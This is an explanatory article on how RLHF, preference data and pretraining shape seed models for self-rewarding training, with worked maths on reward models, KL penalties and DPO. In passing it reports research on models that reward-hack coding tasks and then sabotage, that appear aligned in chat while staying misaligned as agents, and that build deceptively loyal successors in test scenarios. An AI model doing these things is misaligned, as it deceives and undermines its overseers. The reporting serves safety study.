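# Human feedback and the seed model: what RLHF adds and what self-rewarding training tries to replace

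## What a seed model is and how one is made

A self-rewarding language model improves by training on scores it has given to its own answers. It generates several answers to a prompt, grades them, and is trained to produce more answers like those it graded highly. The new model then replaces the old one and the process repeats. Each pass is called a round. The model that enters the first round is the seed model, and it contains much of the human contribution that self-rewarding training still needs. People made it from human writing and, in most cases, human judgements about what a good answer looks like.

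Self-rewarding training grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) proposed the self-rewarding loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* because they thought the size and quality of human preference data limit the models trained on it. Their loop replaces human comparisons in later rounds, but the seed model that starts it is still made with some or all of the steps of RLHF.

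### One prompt, from web text to assistant

The standard order of training comes from InstructGPT, a family of instruction-following models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives "Write a story about a wise frog" as an example prompt, which can illustrate what each stage does.

Training begins with text prediction. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, largely from the internet, and adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to whatever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. A model with only this training is called a base model. Given the sentence about the frog, a base model will continue the text. It may produce a story, but it may just as well produce "Write a story about a foolish owl", since a page containing the first sentence could easily be a list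 of classroom exercises. The base model has learned plenty about frogs and fables, but it was trained to predict text rather than to follow a user's instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. A contractor writes a decent story about a wise frog, and the model trains on the prompt and story together until similar stories become the probable continuation. The model is still learning to predict text, but now someone has written that text as a demonstration. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, and their fine-tuning set covered roughly 13,000 prompts.

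Next, the fine-tuned model produces between four and nine frog stories, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst. Any two of the ranked stories form a preference pair (two answers to one prompt, one marked as better), so nine stories yield 36 pairs. Human judgements used in training, including demonstrations, rankings, comparisons and scores, are called human labels. These labels are noisy; the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

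Ouyang and colleagues used the pairs to train a reward model. They took a fine-tuned model, removed its final layer so that it would output a number instead of words, and trained it to give the preferred story in each pair the higher number. The reward model can then score new frog stories roughly as the contractors would judge them, so nobody has to read them.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model in training, now called the policy (formally, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt), writes a frog story, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring stories more likely. The roughly 31,000 prompts in this stage had no human labels. A penalty keeps the policy close to an earlier model, called the reference model, which here is the fine-tuned one. The parameter β sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, a policy optimized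 hard against a reward model tends to find stories that score well for bad reasons.

The frog example is slightly simplified. Ouyang and colleagues assembled a different dataset for each stage, so a real prompt would not necessarily go through all of them. Many developers now also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The order of the stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of models before and after each stage of training, lists two open models with different sequences. The developers of OLMo 2 7B ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as a correct answer to a sum. The developers of Apertus 1.5 8B put reinforcement learning before DPO and added a final alignment stage.

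### Which of these models is the seed

A developer can start self-training from any model along this line, and people call all of them "seed" models. The choice of seed determines how much human judgement is already in the weights before the first round.

One option is the base model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released a line of models called RL-Zero in which reinforcement learning starts directly from the base model, with no SFT or DPO stage in between. These models are trained on checkable rewards, so they are not self-rewarding, but they show that reinforcement learning can start from a base model. However, the Olmo team deliberately mixed instruction data and written-out reasoning into midtraining, a late stage in making the base model, to prepare it for later training. Such a base model has probably been trained on many requests for stories along with the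 stories, whereas GPT-3's training data would have included such requests largely by accident.

The original self-rewarding experiment began from a fine-tuned model that had not been through RLHF. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned the base version of Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset that also contains human rankings of alternative answers. The seed also had to work as a model judge, meaning a language model prompted to score or compare answers. To create training examples for judging, they had the fine-tuned model write evaluations of other Open Assistant answers, and kept an evaluation only if its scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. They then discarded some of these examples, leaving 1,630. To make the seed, they fine-tuned the base model on the 3,200 answers and the 1,630 judging examples together.

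The team made that seed without a reward model or reinforcement learning, but human preferences still influenced it. The team used only the demonstrations that annotators had ranked highest, and it used human rankings to select the evaluations the model learned from.

Later work often starts from an assistant that has already had preference training. The seed in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat assistant tuned and released by Meta. The researchers fine-tuned it on the judging examples from the earlier experiment and then let it train on its own judgements, by their account with no other human data beyond the seed. In the abstract, they go further and claim the potential for "self-improving models without human supervision". That description holds only if one leaves out the human labels already used to train the seed.

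What a gain from self-training shows therefore depends on the starting model. If that model was a finished assistant, the gain shows that labels already collected can yield further improvement, but it is little evidence about whether anyone could have done without them. The Llama 2 experiment is better evidence on that question because its seed model was made with a few thousand examples. In either case, some of the gain may also come from sharpening, which is training that raises the probability of answers the model already favours. Yuan and colleagues found improvement across most categories of the AlpacaEval benchmark but none in mathematics and logical reasoning, and concluded that their method mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

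### The human inputs, one by one

Human input comes in several kinds, and each enters the model in a different way. People who discuss taking humans out of the loop tend to treat these kinds as one.

| Human input | InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | First self-rewarding model (Yuan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Internet text behind GPT-3 | Text behind base Llama 2 70B |
| Prompts | From contractors at first, then mostly from customers | From Open Assistant, then from a Llama 2 chat assistant shown examples |
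| Demonstrations | Answers to about 13,000 prompts | 3,200 answers |
| Comparisons | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | Rankings that filtered the 1,630 judging examples |
| Written criteria | Instructions to contractors | A five-point scoring prompt |
| Evaluations that decide when to stop | Reward-model scores, used to choose the SFT model | Comparisons by another company's assistant |

Removing one of these human inputs does not remove the others. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods that need progressively less human involvement, gives the example of a reward that a program computes automatically from a reference answer an expert wrote. The survey places methods on a five-level scale. RLHF covers the two lowest levels, because people judge individual answers and the reward model then applies those judgements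 to new ones. Self-rewarding models fall on the boundary just above these levels, and the survey notes that many of them keep a supervised start, human-written prompts or a human-defined format for judging. The scale deliberately measures only what people must keep supplying during learning, not how much human knowledge went in beforehand, so two methods with very different seeds could share a level.

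Written criteria are the easiest of these inputs to overlook, perhaps because they are so short. The scoring prompt in the first self-rewarding experiment is a few lines long and adds up points for qualities such as relevance, usefulness and clarity. Yuan and colleagues compared it with an older prompt that also used five points but described them as separate grades of quality. They gave both prompts to the same fine-tuned model and checked how often it ranked pairs of answers as people had. The model agreed with people 26.6% of the time with the older prompt and 65.1% with the new one. Adding 1,630 judging examples to the training then raised agreement to 78.7%, a smaller gain than the change of prompt had produced.

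The criteria given to human labellers also shape their labels. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A reward model trained on the training labels learns to prioritize helpfulness, even if the contractors would have labelled the same outputs differently under the evaluation instructions.

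The decision to stop training also depends indirectly on human input. During DPO, Yuan and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2, an assistant from Anthropic, compare its answers on 253 prompts with those of the previous copy. No annotator was involved at that point, but Claude 2 had itself been trained with human feedback, so human preferences still influenced which copy was kept.

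### What "aligned" means in a given study

In this literature, "alignment" refers to at least three measurements, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

The most common test in studies of self-training is how often the model's scores put answers in the same order as human rankings, using answers the model has not trained on. Both Yuan and colleagues and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* report a version of this, along with win rates in which GPT-4 picks the better of two answers. These are reasonable tests of whether a model shares the annotators' preferences, but they barely measure safety. A model could rank stories exactly as the annotators did and still comply with a request for bomb-making instructions. The original self-rewarding paper contains no safety evaluation and lists one as future work.

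Refusal of harmful requests needs its own test, because tests of other abilities can miss a change in it. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) used two refusal tests, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe questions, and a classifier marks each response as a refusal or as compliance. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts, and each response is graded for harmfulness between 0 and 1. The paper studied a training method related to self-rewarding, in which a model repeatedly learns to reproduce what it would have written with an extra cue in its prompt. The released models used as starting points refused or safely answered all the harmful training prompts. Over successive rounds, compliance with harmful requests rose while performance on mathematics and instruction-following tasks held steady.

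*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests which action a model picks when the situation gives it an incentive to misbehave and no user is asking for anything harmful. The test uses 4,174 scenarios, written with the help of a language model, that each offer one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor. It can build one that follows the developers' specification, or one that appears to evaluators to follow it but is loyal to the model's own values. The score is how often the model picks the misaligned action. Because the model only has to choose between two options, the test works on base models as well as assistants.

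Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always reduce its rate of misaligned choices. When Tice and colleagues gave their best-scoring base model ordinary SFT and DPO, including many safety examples, that rate rose slightly. They attribute this to the examples, which dealt with misuse by users, such as toxic content and dangerous capabilities, whereas the test scenarios concern deception and power-seeking by the model itself.

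Even a single measure can mislead if its questions look too much like the training data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a model learned to cheat on its rewards in coding tasks, then became more broadly misaligned and even engaged in sabotage. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat evaluations, but it was still misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent.

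## What pretraining on human text supplies

A seed model gets most of its knowledge from learning to predict human writing. Pretraining also gives it some ability to judge answers and some expectations about how an AI assistant behaves, and a self-rewarding loop later relies on both. Pretraining requires an enormous amount of human text but no human labels.

Knowledge is the least disputed part of what pretraining supplies. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) gathers several earlier results on it. Given enough attempts at a problem, a base model finds a correct answer about as often as the same model after further training, and sometimes more often. The two models also choose the next token almost identically, and most of the differences are in stylistic words. Results like these are the basis for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds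 that later training mostly teaches a model a style for presenting what it gained from pretraining.

Wen and colleagues tried to find out how well a model can judge answers before it receives any human feedback. This ability might seem more likely than others to come from feedback, since labellers judge answers.

### Getting judgements out of a base model

Simply asking a base model for a verdict works badly. When Wen and colleagues prompted base versions of Llama 3 this way, the models did no better than chance. They were 48% accurate at judging whether a solution to a school maths problem was correct, and 50% accurate at choosing which of two answers to a user was more helpful and harmless. The researchers got much better judgements with an algorithm called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model.

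Their own small example has four claims:

- lying is more harmless than honesty
- honesty is more harmless than lying
- hacking unit tests (the checks programmers run on code) is more harmless than writing correct code
- writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests

The four claims are unlabelled and form two contradictory pairs, one about honesty and one about correct code. Exactly one claim in each pair must be labelled "true", which leaves four possible labellings. Two of these favour honesty or correct code, but not both. No ordinary idea of harmlessness explains both labels in such a mix, so seeing one makes the other hard to predict. The other two labellings favour both or neither. The base model has trained on a great deal of writing about lying, cheating and harm, and it gives a higher probability to the labelling that favours both.

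The algorithm turns this into a score for a whole dataset D of claims x with provisional labels y:

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled claims}\big)\;-\;I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without I(D), the search could score well by labelling everything "true", which makes every label easy to predict.

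Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with a few claims (usually eight) labelled at random and improves from there. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the current labels, and repairs any contradiction by choosing the consistent combination with the best score. It keeps any change that raises the total score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though the chance of that shrinks as the drop gets bigger and the search goes on. Accepting some of these worse changes keeps the search from settling too early on a poor labelling. The algorithm can also revisit claims it has already labelled, which limits the damage from a bad start. Accuracy fell only moderately even when the researchers made all the starting labels wrong. Finally, they fine-tune the base model on the labels.

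The table gives the accuracy of Llama models that Wen and colleagues fine-tuned on different labels for the same tasks.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (reference) | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (reference) | 81.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% |
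| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (reference) | 77.0% |

The helpfulness task is the closest to RLHF, and on it the base model's own labels beat human ones. But the human training labels came from one annotator per example, while the test answers were majority votes of four people. So ICM predicted a group's judgement slightly better than a model trained on individual opinions did. That is impressive, but the human labels it beat were noisy, and the results were still measured against human judgement.

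Wen and colleagues also tested whether the model could simply tolerate wrong labels. It did worse with labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors. They suspect that ICM's labels work better because they match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the model would also learn its own mistakes easily.

### How far this replaces human labels

The same team tried the method on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The base version labelled which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, and the researchers trained a reward model on these labels. They trained a second reward model on production-grade human labels, then used each to train an assistant by reinforcement learning over 250,000 episodes. The two assistants scored about the same on average, though the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety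 and worse on maths and code. The scores came from a production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, so they reflect another Anthropic model's ratings rather than users' preferences.

A direct test of the reward models was less favourable to ICM. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, the Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels had a higher average accuracy than the one trained on ICM labels, which scored 79%. Most of the reward models in the study were near chance on two difficult subsets, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. However, the ICM model trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat one trained on only 512 human labels by about 6%.

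With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM slightly outperformed even 5,000 human labels. Wen and colleagues expect unsupervised methods to work better once models are broadly better than people at the task, but in this comparison the stronger model gained more from human labels.

People also chose the questions for ICM and wrote the claim that the model had to label, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". The model took the meaning of "harmless" from the human text it was trained on. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of ICM and related methods, makes this dependence explicit by treating the pretrained model as a prior, a starting estimate of which patterns of behaviour are likely. The best prior is the one closest to the process that generated the data, and a pretrained model is the closest available in practice because it has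 trained on the largest sample. On this account, the pipeline as a whole is semi-supervised, even though the labelling step is unsupervised.

The method therefore fails when the model would not use the intended concept by default. Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because coherence cannot reveal a personal preference that the prompt leaves out. Many real preferences are somewhat like this, such as a company's policy on how its assistant should discuss medication.

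Widely shared moral opinions are a much easier case. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) ran ICM on four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 judgements sampled from Norm Bank, a large collection of crowdsourced moral opinions, the labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, matching or beating models fine-tuned on human labels. On ETHICS, a benchmark divided by type of moral question, fine-tuning on human labels still worked best, though ICM came close on most tasks. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense cases, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant.

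"Accurate" here means agreeing with the people who made the benchmark, who for ETHICS were English-speaking annotators in the US, Canada and the UK. The benchmark's longer commonsense cases came from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's behaviour, the sort of page that ends up in pretraining data. The results are good evidence that base models have absorbed common moral opinion. They are weaker evidence of moral reasoning, though Alizadeh and colleagues describe them as moral reasoning.

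The same team also tested whether models affirm human rights equally for 213 social identities. Error rates were about 12% for base models, 10% for chat models and 4% with ICM. Some of the statements are ambiguous, though. A model that labels "women have the right to equal pay" false may be describing the world accurately, and errors fell for all models when the wording was changed to "should have".

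A model can also have the right concept and still sort answers by something else. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave base Llama models political statements and asked which were factually correct. Most of the methods they tried sorted the statements by political leaning instead. In another test, they showed correct and incorrect maths solutions with a remark that some character agreed with one of them, chosen at random, and accuracy dropped. They also mixed maths problems with political opinions, where a good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. No method did reliably well on any of these tests. They did not test ICM itself, but they included a related method that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. Canavan and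 colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks make these methods look better than they are, because truth is often the most obvious difference between the answers.

### Why the same preference data can produce different judges

Training a reward model on human comparisons only partly avoids the problem, even though people decide which answer wins. A reward model starts as a language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it keeps some of that model's leanings.

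Researchers tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work using this method, a Gemma-based reward model had scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across 27 positively worded versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher, such as "friends". The pattern reversed across 27 negative versions, such as those asking for the worst thing ever, as expected if the two families' scores reflect different values. The difference was medium-sized by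 the usual statistical standard.

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the language models themselves assign to these words, including the base versions. The mathematics of RLHF offers another way to see it. In theory, RLHF with reward r and penalty strength β turns a reference model into this policy:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

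Rearranging the formula gives the reward that would turn any one model into any other:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it does not affect how the answers rank. Christian and colleagues asked what reward would turn a small Gemma assistant into a small Llama one, weighting the scores so that words neither model would use did not dominate. "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored lowest except for a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

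To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed early in training, and levelled off after about a third of the run. It never closed with the 77,000 preference pairs in that dataset. In further runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even with that many, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma.

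The usual way of fitting a reward model explains how this can happen. For each preference pair, training minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the answer people preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ converts the difference between their scores into a probability. The loss falls when the preferred answer gets the higher score. It involves only the answers in the dataset, and many different reward models can put those in the right order. A thousand rankings of frog stories constrain the scores of frog stories, but they hardly settle whether freedom is greater than love. For questions like that, the score depends largely on the associations the model had before training began. More varied pairs leave fewer such gaps.

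The evidence is limited mostly to one-word answers and a few dimensions of value. Christian and colleagues started their own reward models from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, which had already been through their companies' assistant training. The split also appears in the base models, which suggests that it began in pretraining, but the reward-model runs cannot separate the influence of pretraining from that of assistant training. They also trained only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save computing power, which may preserve more of the starting model than full training would.

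In the first formula above, the starting model's leanings affect both the policy, through π_ref, and the reward, through r. In ordinary RLHF, a developer can build the reward model from a different model family, but in a self-rewarding loop the same model writes and scores the answers, so any leaning in its answers is likely to appear in its scores too. The seed model in the original experiment learned to judge from 1,630 written evaluations, far fewer than the 100,000 preference pairs, although the two kinds of example are not directly comparable.

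### The alignment prior

Pretraining data also contain much text about AI, from *The Terminator* to research papers on deception. Tice and colleagues, whose two-option test of misaligned choices appeared in the previous section, studied whether this text affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI. They use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt gives it a persona. A base model given the prompt "You are an AI assistant" continues the text with whatever such a character would plausibly do, based on its training text.

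Tice and colleagues pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model got the unfiltered data. For another, they used a blocklist to remove documents about AI, which caught about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two got the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs chose the misaligned action in one model's synthetic documents and the aligned action in the other's.

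The researchers wrote these documents around 2,671 of the test questions, derived from articles about AI safety. They held back another 1,503 questions, derived from textbooks, and wrote no documents for those. All four models then went through identical SFT and DPO. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two columns are for the finished assistants with a system prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

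| Pretraining data | Base model, article questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI documents removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The clearest result is in the bottom row. Aligned examples reduced misaligned choices far more than filtering did, and the effect carried over to the held-out questions and persisted after post-training. Without the system prompt, the unfiltered model made misaligned choices 35% of the time, compared with 13% for the model trained with aligned examples.

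The evidence that ordinary text about AI does harm is weaker. The unfiltered base model's rate was close to the 50% that random choice would give, and adding misaligned examples changed it by only six points on the article questions and not at all on the others. The filtered model's lower rate is better evidence, though the blocklist also removed a lot of harmless technical writing.

The third row is awkward because the model trained on misaligned examples ended up better after post-training than the unfiltered one, 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target, an idea from other work on toxic text, but they did not test this. The benefit disappeared when they added the misaligned examples late. Models that saw them only in midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens of extra pretraining, ended at 42%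 and 43%. Each condition had a single training run, so the 21% is too little evidence to base a training method on.

Part of the improvement to 9% may come from human feedback rather than from human text alone, because the language models that wrote the synthetic documents included finished assistants such as GPT-5 Mini, which had been trained with that feedback. The documents also closely resembled the test. When Tice and colleagues instead added fiction with kindly AI characters, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, misaligned choices fell much less. The experiment shows that pretraining data can shape an alignment prior, but it worked well only when the documents covered situations like those in the test.

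The models were small by current standards, and picking between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The post-training included no reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 7B, an open assistant from another team, which made misaligned choices 8% of the time on the same questions with the same system prompt. It was more capable and was trained differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests there are other ways to reach a low score on this test.

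*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to character traits. Adding one while the model runs makes the trait stronger. Vectors taken from early in pretraining still had this effect on the model after post-training. The paper concludes that post-training only makes a persona stronger or weaker. That is a strong reading of the result, since adding a vector can still strengthen a trait even if post-training has changed how the model normally behaves.

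Anyone who wants to improve a seed without pretraining a new one needs to know when the alignment prior forms. Tice and colleagues found that aligned documents added in the final billion tokens worked as well as documents spread throughout pretraining, with both models ending at 9% on the article questions. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found otherwise. They inserted short first-person reflections, written by a language model to fit a list of values, into about 10% of pretraining documents. They then tested 3-billion-parameter models on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them. Models trained on the reflections from the start chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than models trained on them only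 near the end, which did no better than models trained without them.

Differences between the tests may explain the disagreement. Tice and colleagues' documents covered much the same dangers as their test questions, even the held-out ones, while Minder and colleagues' dilemmas were further from the training data. Examples introduced late in training may be enough to teach a model what to do in familiar situations without changing much else. The advantage of starting early may also depend on scale, since it was only about 4 points in a smaller model with less training.

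In Minder and colleagues' experiment, most of the improvement on the dilemmas vanished when the SFT answers were ordinary ones instead of answers written in the same reflective style and with the same values. Pretraining still had some effect without matching SFT examples. When the researchers removed every SFT example that cited a given article of the values list, models that had seen the reflections from the start still cited it about a fifth as often as before, while models that had not seen them never did. Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training cannot install values a model did not learn in pretraining. However, their post-training was SFT on 300,000 conversations, with no preference pairs or reinforcement learning, so they have not ruled out that human feedback could install such values.

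## What human feedback adds, wanted and unwanted

Minder and colleagues trained their assistants only to imitate example answers, so their experiment did not show what human preferences might add. In preference training, the developer instead takes answers that a model could already give and makes some of them more likely than others. The mathematics of this change helps explain why RLHF makes assistants more useful and why it can also make them agree with their users too readily.

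### From comparisons to a policy

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. This is especially true of qualities such as tone and harmlessness, which have no single correct example to copy. Their survey takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa but advised the user to check, since its information might be old. The person preferred the second answer, which was more accurate but also longer and more cautious. The label does not record which of these qualities led to the preference, so a reward model has to learn this from many pairs.

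To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

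Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of one point gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of two points gives it 88%. Minimizing the loss from the previous section, −log σ of the gap, finds the scores that make the actual labels most probable. If the reward model scores one answer two points above another, the loss is about 0.13 when the person chose that answer and about 2.13 when they chose the other, so the loss is largest when the model is confidently wrong.

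Reward model training uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every answer's score has no effect on it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted InstructGPT's reward scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They instead processed each ranking as one unit.

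The policy then has to earn a high reward without moving too far from the reference model. For each prompt, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers the reference model rarely gives.

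One rearrangement shows why the best policy has the form given in the previous section. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Nothing the policy does can change Z(x), and a divergence is never below zero. The objective is therefore highest when the policy equals π\*, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward and then rescales.

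Suppose a fine-tuned model can respond to the request for a frog story in three ways. The table shows how the formula affects these three answers and a fourth that the model never gives.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull story | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Decent story | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Excellent story | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
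| Story in Latin verse | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 1, the three weights are 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39. Dividing each by their total, 2.15, gives the probabilities. Always telling the excellent story would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of log 10, about 2.3, for a net score of −0.3. The unchanged reference model scores 0.5, and the best policy scores 0.77. Halving β reduces the penalty for departing from the reference model, and the excellent story becomes the usual answer.

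The Latin story's probability stays at zero however much people would have liked it, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Real language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities have much the same effect. At β = 1, an answer with a reference probability of one in a million must score about 14 points higher than an answer the reference model nearly always gives to become as likely. It would probably never appear in training for the reward model to score. SFT doesn't have this limit, because a contractor can write a story in Latin verse and the model can be trained on it.

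The penalty also applies only to one round. If a developer makes the trained policy the new reference model and repeats the process with the same rewards, the weights multiply again. Two rounds at β = 1 produce exactly the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. A self-rewarding loop that resets its reference model each round can therefore drift far from the seed model in small steps.

All this describes the ideal solution. In practice, developers have often used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that approaches it through many small updates. Because the answers share the same network weights, making one more likely can also change the probability of others in ways the formula leaves out.

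### Skipping the reward model

DPO comes from running the formula backwards, the same rearrangement that Christian and colleagues used to find the reward that would turn one model into another. The reward is β log(π\*/π_ref) plus β log Z(x), and Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But it is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. Putting the policy in training in place of π\* gives the DPO loss:

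$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

In the frog story example, the gap between the two stories' rewards can be recovered from the changes in their probabilities. At β = 1, the excellent story's probability rose from 0.10 to 0.34, and the logarithm of the ratio of new to old is 1.23. The dull story's probability fell from 0.60 to 0.28, which gives −0.77. The difference between the two logarithms is 2, exactly the gap between the rewards. A developer can therefore fit the policy to the preference pairs directly, and the reward is implicit in how far each probability has moved.

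*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO and reports that it matched or outperformed PPO-based RLHF with hardly any tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes it as simpler and more stable. The 2023 paper left open how well a DPO policy handles unfamiliar prompts compared with one that learned from an explicit reward model. One reason to expect a difference is that a reward model can score new answers as the policy writes them, while basic DPO learns only from a fixed set of pairs. In the self-rewarding experiment, Yuan and colleagues used DPO but partly restored the scoring of new answers by having the model write and score them each round.

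### What each stage added to InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues' comparison of the training stages of InstructGPT, an older system, helps separate the effect of preferences from that of demonstrations. Their contractors supplied about 13,000 demonstrations and ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, which yielded somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million preference pairs.

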